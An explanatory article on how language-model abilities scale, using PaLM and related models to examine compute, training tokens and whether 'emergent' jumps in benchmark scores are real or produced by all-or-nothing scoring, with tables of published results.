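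Tay and colleagues' results are also relevant to the shortage of text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the extra stage helped most in the middle of training and less as the model neared its limit. For PaLM 540B the benefit was still growing at 780 billion tokens, and they concluded that the model had "significant headroom" left. But they had enough compute for only three starting points at that size. Some of the gains are also within the usual variation between papers' measurements. On GSM8K, U-PaLM scored 58.5% against 54.9% for PaLM in their tests, but the chain-of-thought paper had measured PaLM at 56.9%.

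Instruction tuning is a different kind of extra training. *Better Language Models Without Massive Compute* (Wei and Tay, 2022) describes Flan-PaLM, which Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, some with written reasoning. This took 0.2% of PaLM's original training compute. The models did better on tasks left out of the fine-tuning when they had more parameters and when they were fine-tuned on more tasks. Combining instruction tuning with the U-PaLM method raised the average over four sets of hard tests by 10%.

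Touvron and colleagues give MMLU scores for PaLM 62B that show the effects of longer training and instruction tuning. Instruction tuning raised the original model's score from 55.1% to 59.6% and the longer-trained copy's from 62.8% to 66.1%. With both changes, the 62-billion-parameter model came within about three points of PaLM 540B. The comparison slightly favours the smaller model, because instruction tuning uses labelled examples and PaLM 540B had only a few-shot prompt. Google also instruction-tuned the 540B model, so these results aren't evidence against size, but they do show that a raw few-shot score understates what a model of a given size can do.

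### PaLM 2

When Google released PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, in May 2023, it said the largest version was significantly smaller than PaLM but had used more training compute, and that it did significantly better at reasoning, translation and generating text. Google gave no sizes, but CNBC reported leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens. Those would mean about 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost three times PaLM's compute, and about 11 tokens per parameter.

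If those figures are right, the 2022 formula gives PaLM 2 a reducible loss of about 0.17. A bigger PaLM trained with the same compute on the original 780 billion tokens would have had 1.6 trillion parameters and a loss of 0.22. PaLM 2 cannot settle the question, though, because Google also changed the data, the architecture and the training objective, and credited all of them with the improvement.

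### Dividing up the gain

Comparing PaLM's three sizes roughly separates the sources of its lead over GPT-3. PaLM 62B is about a third the size of GPT-3 and used about the same compute, so any gains it made over GPT-3 came from its training data, model design or training method. The rest of PaLM's lead came with the increase to 540 billion parameters.

| Test | Gain from GPT-3 to PaLM 62B (points) | Gain from PaLM 62B to PaLM 540B (points) |
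|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| WinoGrande | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural Questions | −2.3 | 12.0 |

By this count, size accounts for the whole gain on Natural Questions, about 60% of it on MMLU and less than 40% on WinoGrande. These shares are only a guide, because the last step multiplied both parameters and compute by almost nine, and the longer-trained PaLM 62B achieved about half of that step's MMLU gain with no added parameters. The shares might also have been different if Google had enlarged GPT-3 first and then improved its data.

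Tuning may also distort estimates of the gain from size. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 settings for each size, they could not see a scaling law, and they needed 256 for an accurate one. Researchers who do equally little tuning at every size will therefore underestimate small models and exaggerate the benefit of growth. Lourie and colleagues tested nothing larger than 268 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the PaLM family.

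A clean experiment would require training several models at PaLM's scale and varying one factor at a time, but training PaLM alone took about 7 million chip-hours.

### Size and algorithms in 2026

Since PaLM, model size has become harder to define because Google has moved from dense to sparse models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues still described sparse mixture-of-experts models as one of several new directions that had "not yet seen widespread adoption". Hoffmann and colleagues thought the advantage of sparse models seemed to shrink at very large sizes, though they noted that the study behind this view had kept the amount of training text fixed. Only the parameters that act on each token count toward training compute, so developers can enlarge a sparse model without a proportional increase in compute. The Chinchilla law was fitted to dense models and does not account for this.

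Developers also depart from 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a small one trained far past that ratio. Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was still improving after a trillion tokens, while the ratio gives about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model.

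Estimates of algorithmic progress try to measure the gains from everything besides compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a sixth each year. LLaMA 65B roughly fits this estimate, since it came close to PaLM on many tests less than a year later with between a fifth and a quarter of the compute. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives an informed guess, rather than a measurement, that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress, with larger training runs and spending on data making up the rest.

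Recent gains have come less from pretraining, the stage of training that the Chinchilla law describes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this progress. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, listed this as one drawback of using loss to limit the pace of AI development when he published the company's loss curve in December 2026. Kaplan also wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, at most 40 times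 PaLM's compute.

He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms and compute are hard to separate here as well, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips.

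## Tasks on which scores jumped with scale

PaLM's average scores rose fairly smoothly with its size, but on some tasks the models did no better than guessing until they were large enough. LessWrong's *PaLM* (2022), a wiki entry that a forum user wrote two days after the announcement, repeats Google's claim that the model showed "discontinuous jumps in capabilities".

### What counts as emergent

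In a 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large systems have properties that nobody could work out from their parts alone.

Wei and colleagues identify emergent abilities by plotting task scores against training compute, with compute on a base-10 logarithmic scale. On an emergent task, the score stays at chance level up to some amount of compute, then rises well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to ice.

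When scores rise smoothly with scale, people can estimate how the next model will do by extrapolating from smaller ones. On an emergent task, the small models' scores are flat, so extrapolating from them would predict that the next model will fail too.

An emergent ability is defined as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This includes abilities whose scores rise gradually from chance over a hundredfold increase in compute, though few people would call that a jump. Wei and colleagues add that the threshold isn't fixed for a task, since a model trained on better data may reach it with less compute.

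### Word in Context

The main PaLM example is Word in Context (WiC). The model reads two sentences that share a word and decides whether the word means the same thing in both. For "They had lunch on the bank of the river" and "The bank raised its fees", the answer is no. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The largest GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the official test set with 32 examples in the prompt, no better than chance. It had reached about 55% on the development set, but Wei and colleagues note that this above-chance result did not carry over to the test set and did not seem to come from scale. Chinchilla, given one example, also did no better than chance.

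OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on WiC because its decoder-only design processes the first sentence without any knowledge of the second. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM is also decoder-only. Its 62-billion-parameter version, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, stayed near chance, but the 540-billion-parameter version scored clearly above it. Wei and colleagues concluded that a larger model of the same type had been enough to raise the score. Google Research's summary for a wider audience, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, puts the threshold for WiC above 10²⁴ FLOP.

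That threshold depends on how many examples the prompt contains. Three months before PaLM, Smith and colleagues reported that Megatron-Turing NLG, trained with about a third of PaLM's compute, scored 58.5% on WiC with a few-shot prompt and 51.3% with one example. All of these scores are low compared with the 77.9% reached by a fine-tuned system based on T5.

The rise also looks less sudden when there are measurements between the two PaLM sizes. Tay and colleagues tested copies of PaLM 540B that Google had saved during training, with no examples in the prompt. They repeated the test after their short extra stage of training, in which the model reads part of each text in both directions.

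| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | PaLM 540B on WiC (%) | After the extra training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 50.8 | 52.2 |
| 329 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 53.8 | 58.0 |
| 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 59.1 | 62.2 |

PaLM gained three points while its compute rose 1.8-fold, then another five while it rose a further 2.4-fold. These are partly trained copies of one model, so they don't quite reproduce the curve in the survey, but they cover most of the gap between 62 and 540 billion parameters and show scores rising across it. The last column also partly supports OpenAI's researchers, since with some training in both directions, the copy from 329 billion tokens came within about a point of the finished PaLM.

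### Arithmetic and general knowledge

Three-digit addition and subtraction, where random guessing would score close to zero, are an older example. Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's threshold for these problems at 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10²² FLOP), and for four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion parameters (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP). But in OpenAI's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of the three-digit problems right, while the 175-billion-parameter model got 80% of the additions and 94% of the subtractions. If the threshold meant a usable skill rather than the first sign of one, it would be at the larger model.

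The threshold also differs between model families. On a BIG-bench task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models began to succeed at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA models only at about 10²³.

On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, no GPT-3, Gopher or Chinchilla model trained with about 10²² FLOP or less beat guessing on average. The largest model in each family, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, easily did. In the survey, the largest Gopher model used 43 times as much compute as the second-largest, and the largest Chinchilla model used 66 times as much, so the thresholds for those families could lie anywhere in those ranges. PaLM's results narrow the range somewhat, since its 8-billion-parameter model scored at chance with 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and its 62-billion-parameter model answered more than half the questions correctly with 2.9 × 10²³.

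### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also apply the term to ways of prompting or fine-tuning a model. They call a technique emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Here are some of their examples:

| Technique | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to write out the steps of eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
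| Chain-of-thought prompting on math problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Asking the model to think step by step, with no examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Adding explanations to the examples in the prompt | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

The thresholds in this table differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so "large enough" can mean very different sizes.

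In the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues examined why it fails in smaller models. These models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did with ordinary prompts. PaLM 62B often skipped a step or misunderstood the question, and PaLM 540B corrected a large share of those errors.

The model size at which instruction tuning helped fell as researchers improved the method. At first it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Another group soon made it work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training, and human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to much larger ones.

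### Sorting the BIG-bench tasks

To find out how common emergence is, Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their scaling curves:

| Group | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth: scores rise steadily with size | 58 | simple arithmetic, understanding dates |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | unscrambling words, spotting irony |
| Emergent with PaLM: all earlier models near chance | 42 | guessing films from emoji, spotting logical fallacies |
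| Flat: no model better than chance | 45 | sudoku, finding checkmate in one move |
| Other | 40 | spelling bee, recommending films |

About a third of the tasks (67) are emergent by this count. Of the 40 in the last group, scores on 27 were above chance and did not depend on model size, while scores on five fell as models grew. The remaining eight had too few questions, incomplete results or odd curves.

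Wei and colleagues used BIG-bench's keyword tags to look for types of task that tend to be emergent, but found no clear pattern. The share of emergent tasks was highest in analogies, word senses, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. It was relatively low in arithmetic and mathematics, which surprised them because some of the first examples of emergence came from arithmetic. The flat tasks were easier to understand. Eight of the 13 tasks tagged as visual reasoning were flat, and these models handle only text.

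Jason Wei, the survey's first author, later broke the emergent tasks down by the model that first beat chance. These are the counts that Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, gives, with each model's training compute:

| First model above chance | Tasks | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B | 2 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 175B | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA 137B | 8 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
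| PaLM 8B | 3 | 3.7 × 10²² |
| PaLM 62B | 14 | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM 540B | 25 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Of the 42 tasks that count as "emergent with PaLM", 17 did not need the largest PaLM, because a smaller version also beat chance. On three of them (debugging code, judging whether a question comes with enough information, and reading comprehension in Persian), even PaLM 8B did so, though Google trained it with an eighth of GPT-3's compute. Size cannot explain those three results. PaLM's training text is a more likely cause, at least for Persian. Only 25 of the 210 tasks, or 12%, required PaLM 540B to beat chance.

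Wei's list of 137 emergent abilities consists of 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, 7 tests from other papers and 12 techniques. More than a third of the list comes from MMLU, a single exam whose subjects are counted separately. On 44 of those subjects, the first model to score above chance was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the next smaller Chinchilla had 7 billion parameters.

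In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) favor a stricter standard for emergence than a jump in scores. Under this standard, from the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, an ability counts as emergent only if there is evidence of a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behavior. Nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities this way.

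### Weak points in the labels

Two of the survey's co-authors sorted the tasks by hand. They acknowledged that "near-random" has no precise meaning and that any fixed rule would also involve subjective choices. They agreed on every task they labeled emergent, but they worked together, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They published the full list, so others can check it.

Some of the tests are also very small. The one on logical arguments has 32 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, and a model could seem to rise above chance by luck.

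Wei lists 25 tasks as having emerged at 540 billion parameters, but that label indicates little about how well a model performed on them. When Tay and colleagues gave PaLM 540B five examples per prompt, it scored 97.7% on one of these tasks, a set of what-if questions called CRASS AI. It scored 54.2% on another, hyperbaton, which asks which of two sentences has its adjectives in the natural order. Guessing gives 50% on that task.

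Google tested three sizes of PaLM, and none fell between 62B and 540B parameters, an almost ninefold gap. The results can therefore show that a score rose between those two models, but not where or how fast it rose. An ability that appears suddenly at 500 billion parameters could produce the same two scores as one that grows steadily from 70 billion.

Further training can also lower the model size a task requires. After Tay and colleagues' extra training stage, the 62-billion-parameter model could do several tasks that had previously needed 540 billion parameters, including CRASS AI and choosing the moral of a fable. In the geometric shapes task, the model must name a figure from its drawing commands. For example, "M 31,29 L 34,76 L 82,16 L 31,29" is a triangle. On this task, as on Navigate, the extra training brought even the 8-billion-parameter model above the original PaLM 540B.

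The choice of score can also make gradual progress look sudden. Wei and colleagues suspected this and found that the loss on six emergent tasks was already improving in models whose accuracy was still at chance.

### BIG-bench's measure of breakthroughs

BIG-bench's organizers had a way to find jumps without human judges. As Berti and colleagues describe, they defined two measures, linearity and "breakthroughness". Linearity is high when scores rise in even steps. Breakthroughness is high when most of the gain comes in one step:

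B = s × (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. The sign s is +1 if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest score, and −1 otherwise.

Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40. The steps are 1, 1, 1 and 36, the median of their squares is 1, and B is 39. If the scores are 1, 11, 21, 30 and 40 instead, the total gain is the same but the typical step is 10, so B is 3.9.

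The tasks with high breakthroughness include figure-of-speech detection, mixed arithmetic and identifying chemical elements from the periodic table. Wei and colleagues also call the first two emergent, but they list the periodic table task as smooth. The two methods use different criteria, and breakthroughness ignores chance level, so a task can have high breakthroughness even if small models could already do part of it.

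The measure needs many model sizes. The PaLM family has only three, which gives two steps, and the median of two steps is their average. Scores of 0, 0 and 40 would give B = 1.4, while scores of 0, 20 and 40 would give B = 2, so the steady rise would count as a bigger breakthrough than the sudden jump.

### Scores that fall as models grow

On a few tasks, larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 entries in two rounds and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some that entrants could not access. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each, and no entry qualified for a higher prize. Most of the tasks are easy for people, with crowd workers agreeing with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

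McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- **Strong memories.** A larger model knows common text better and may repeat it against instructions. In one task, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value.
- **Imitation of human errors.** Training text contains bad reasoning, which a better predictor copies more faithfully.
- **A distracting easier task.** In a set of questions with "not" added, the model may answer the original question.
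- **Misleading examples.** The examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule.

The hindsight neglect task has misleading examples. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50. The expected result is −0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = −$85, so taking the bet is a mistake even if the player wins. In the prompt's examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can answer correctly by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so looking only at the outcome gives the wrong answer.

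The largest models in the contest had used less than a quarter of PaLM's training compute. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same eleven tasks on PaLM and added a 1-billion-parameter version, trained on 40 billion tokens. These are some of the scores, in percent correct:

| Task | PaLM 1B | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
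| Rounding to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Famous quotes with a changed ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefined symbols | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Arithmetic with repeated answers | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |

"Inverse scaling can become U-shaped" reports that scores on six of the eleven Inverse Scaling Prize tasks fell and then recovered as models grew, a pattern it calls U-shaped. Scores on four other tasks kept falling, and scores on the remaining one, the arithmetic task, improved at every size.

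Google's researchers speculate that each task contains an easier distractor task. The smallest models can do neither and score near chance. Medium-sized models can do the distractor, so they score below chance, as PaLM 8B did with 20% on hindsight neglect. The largest models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The largest model can still do badly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On the changed quotes, PaLM 540B was still worse than the 1-billion-parameter model. The labels also involve judgement. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input, PaLM's loss went from 0.3 to 1.8 to 2.2 and then fell to 1.7. The researchers put this task in the group that kept getting worse, although the last step was an improvement.

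Adding one solved example to the prompt also changed the trend on all four tasks where scores had worsened with scale, making it U-shaped or flat. When the example included the reasoning, PaLM 540B's score on questions with "not" added rose from 40.0% to 89.0%.

McKenzie and colleagues found that, on the hidden-instructions task, models at first improved with scale and then got worse. PaLM showed a milder reversal on the changed quotes when its prompt included written reasoning. Its score rose from 4.5% at 1 billion parameters to 77.1% at 8 billion and 90.4% at 62 billion, then fell to 82.5% at 540 billion.

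## Whether the jumps are real or produced by the scoring

A gradual improvement can look sudden if a test gives no credit for near misses. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University argued that this probably explained most of the published jumps, including those that Wei and colleagues had collected. Other researchers have replied with experiments, and some have trained the same small model many times to see whether abilities do appear suddenly.

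### How steady progress turns into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that a model gives to the correct token therefore rises smoothly too. But many tests award a point only if every token of the answer is correct. For an answer of L tokens, the chance of that is about

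p^L

The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. The three researchers acknowledge that they aren't, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

The alternative is to count mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues used token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its average is roughly L × (1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens, the two scores compare as follows:

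| Probability of each correct token (p) | Chance that all ten are correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two mistakes per answer but barely changes the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and lifts the score from 3% to 35%. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to hurdling. An athlete's jump height grows a little with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

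Multiple-choice tests have a cut-off because only the model's most probable option counts. On a yes-or-no question, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a fail into a pass. The Brier score has no cut-off because it squares the difference between the model's probability and the correct value, 1 or 0. In this example it would fall from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

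These formulas give steep but smooth curves. Suppose the loss per token starts at 0.69 and halves each time the model gets ten times larger. The exact-match scores on ten-token answers would then be 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%, a steady climb over four orders of magnitude. Someone who tested only the first and third models would see 0.1% and 18% with nothing in between. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attribute the apparent jumps partly to the scarcity of large models. PaLM is an obvious case, since its two largest sizes differ by a factor of nine.

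Small test sets also make gradual gains look more sudden. On a test with n questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1/n. A model that can answer 0.1% of such questions has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. A family of models that improves from 0.01% to 0.1% to 10% will therefore seem, on the 100-question test, to have no ability until the last step.

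### Rescoring GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 because OpenAI offered public access to versions with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave each model two worked examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size. They then generated more test questions, and every model, even the smallest, scored above chance by exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

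The rescoring is the clearest evidence that the scoring produced the jumps, because the model outputs stayed the same. Calling the curve "smooth" is a little generous, though. It has only four points, and the two largest models differ 26-fold in size, so the data can't show what happens between them.

For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to work from published scores. Using the benchmark's own breakthroughness measure, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 metrics. Of the jumps that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer's team also noted that anyone who searches enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families) multiply to 88,000.

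The survey is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. Many of the 39 scores are specialized, such as one for gender bias, and probably apply to only a few tasks, so few jumps could have appeared under them. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those two scores. If that share is also high, most jumps would appear under those scores whatever caused them.

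"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzed outputs from one model family, LaMDA. On tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. This comparison became the most disputed part of the paper.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment they used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the same task by the share of pictures whose error fell below a fixed limit, and for some limits this score jumped at a certain network size. In another experiment, small transformers labelled handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of sequences with every label correct jumped.

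A scoring rule can produce a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but this does not show that it produced any particular published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their doubts concerned the examples published so far.

### Scores with partial credit

Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection in their survey. They found that the loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks improved before the scores did. This supports the scoring argument, but the details support it less clearly.

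Three of the tasks require the model to write an answer. On those, the loss curve bends at about the model size where the score starts to rise sharply, so a continuous measure also shows a change there. The other three tasks are multiple-choice. On those, the loss improved for wrong answers as well as right ones, because larger models give fewer extreme probabilities. Accuracy rose only at the size where the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to diverge. A falling loss on the correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model is getting better at choosing it.

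Wei and colleagues also rescored three writing tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit for answers that resemble the correct one, and the jumps remained. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring is at best part of the explanation, and that it can't explain why a model's intermediate steps should suddenly become better than random.

This reply has a weakness, because a score can give partial credit and still be far from linear. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, the version of ROUGE that BIG-bench uses dropped sharply when the error rate per token went from 5% to 10%. BLEU is based on matching runs of several words, so scattered mistakes also lower it heavily. A plain count of wrong tokens would make the partial-credit results more convincing, but it would not settle the matter for multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single choice. For those, the argument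 depends on the Brier score.

### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, plotted abilities against loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested a saved copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They used twelve tests, six in each language.

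Models with the same loss got the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, including TriviaQA and WinoGrande, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on (geometric) average. The 28 smaller models, trained on up to 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on these four tests.

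If the text is fixed, a loss threshold is also a size threshold, since a larger model reaches a lower loss, but a model can also reach the threshold through more training. That fits the finding that PaLM 62B beat chance on tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, although their losses aren't directly comparable because each developer used different text and a different vocabulary. For the same reason, the figure of 2.2 can't be applied to other models.

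Du and colleagues then repeated the MMLU analysis with the Brier score. It did improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. However, part of the improvement has nothing to do with answering questions. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four. Compare two models that ignore the question entirely:

- One always gives option A a probability of 1. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5.
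- The other gives each option 0.25. It scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 every time.

A model's Brier score may fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model spreads its probability more evenly across the options. Only a score below 0.75 shows that it uses the question, and on MMLU the models scored below 0.75 only after their loss fell below the threshold. The probability of the correct option, another continuous measure, started to rise at the same threshold.

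They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on two of the four tasks, and 0.1875 and 0.16 on the others. Only the largest LaMDA would have done better than guessing, so the smooth curves would hide the jump. The assumption is speculative, based on one score that would otherwise look too low. Even if it is wrong, a continuous score needs to be compared with chance, just as accuracy does.

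Du and colleagues found that once the loss falls below a threshold, scores climb gradually as it falls further. An ability can therefore be completely absent above one value of the loss, as Wei and colleagues' definition requires, and still develop gradually below it. The change at the threshold does not show what the models lacked before reaching it. On MMLU, they may have lacked knowledge or been unable to handle the multiple-choice format.

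### Tasks that need a minimum depth

Some tasks are impossible for a network with too few layers, however anyone scores them. Wei and colleagues suggested this informally, reasoning that a problem with many steps in sequence might need at least as many layers. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out the minimum for one such problem, called retrieval. A simple version is

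```
a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?
```

To answer, the model has to follow the chain from c to b to a to 3. A transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow a chain of D steps. The proof treats attention as a flow of information between positions in the text. It assumes that a position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and that it then copies everything stored there. Under these assumptions, each layer can at most triple the stretch of the chain that a position has gathered, so a chain of 4 steps needs at least two layers and a chain of 5 needs at least three.

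Muşat also trained eight small transformers at each depth from one to eight layers, and longer chains did need more layers. Learning succeeded only if the training targets included the intermediate links as well as the final answer. Without them, every network failed on a chain of three steps, even with eight layers. In a larger network with 24 layers, attention heads appeared one after another. The first appeared after a long period of slow learning and could follow one link, and later heads reused it to follow the next ones.

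Muşat calls the result "a very strong counterargument" to the claim that emergence is a mirage. It refutes the broadest form of that claim, since a network below the minimum depth will fail under every sensible score, but it explains little about the jumps in large models. PaLM has 118 layers, and by the formula even 12 could be enough for a chain of 265,000 steps. The true requirement is higher because the proof ignores limits on memory and the difficulty of training, but nobody has shown that a published jump occurred at the depth where a model first met the requirement. Chain-of-thought prompting also lets a model write down intermediate results, so it does not have to follow the whole chain in one pass.

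### The same model with different random seeds

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a curve of scores against size has one run per point, which matters if luck affects the scores. A number called the seed sets the random parameters a model starts with and usually also the order of its training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models that differed only in their seeds.

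In their main experiment, small transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size. The very small models all failed. Larger models fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably have seen that jump.

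Single runs can be misleading. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of a failure followed by a success, which looks like a new ability, and a 16% chance of the reverse, which looks like an ability that larger models lose. On a toy counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that the average score fell over some range of sizes while the average among successful runs kept rising. They suspect that U-shaped curves can arise in this way, but they did not test this on the tasks where PaLM's scores fell and recovered.

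Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still split into two groups, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split. This is a serious problem for the idea that better scoring will always smooth out a jump.

Their results also show that the size at which an ability usually appears can be well above the size at which it first becomes possible. The split appeared abruptly at three layers or two attention heads per layer, which they take to be the minimum size at which the task can be learned, but most runs did not succeed until the models were larger. Models with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on.

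Hundreds of full training runs on a large model would cost far too much, so for MMLU they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random numbers, then continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU-style questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture.

| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the training mix | Result over 80 runs |
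|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | Two groups, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | All runs around or above 25% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | All runs around or above 25% |

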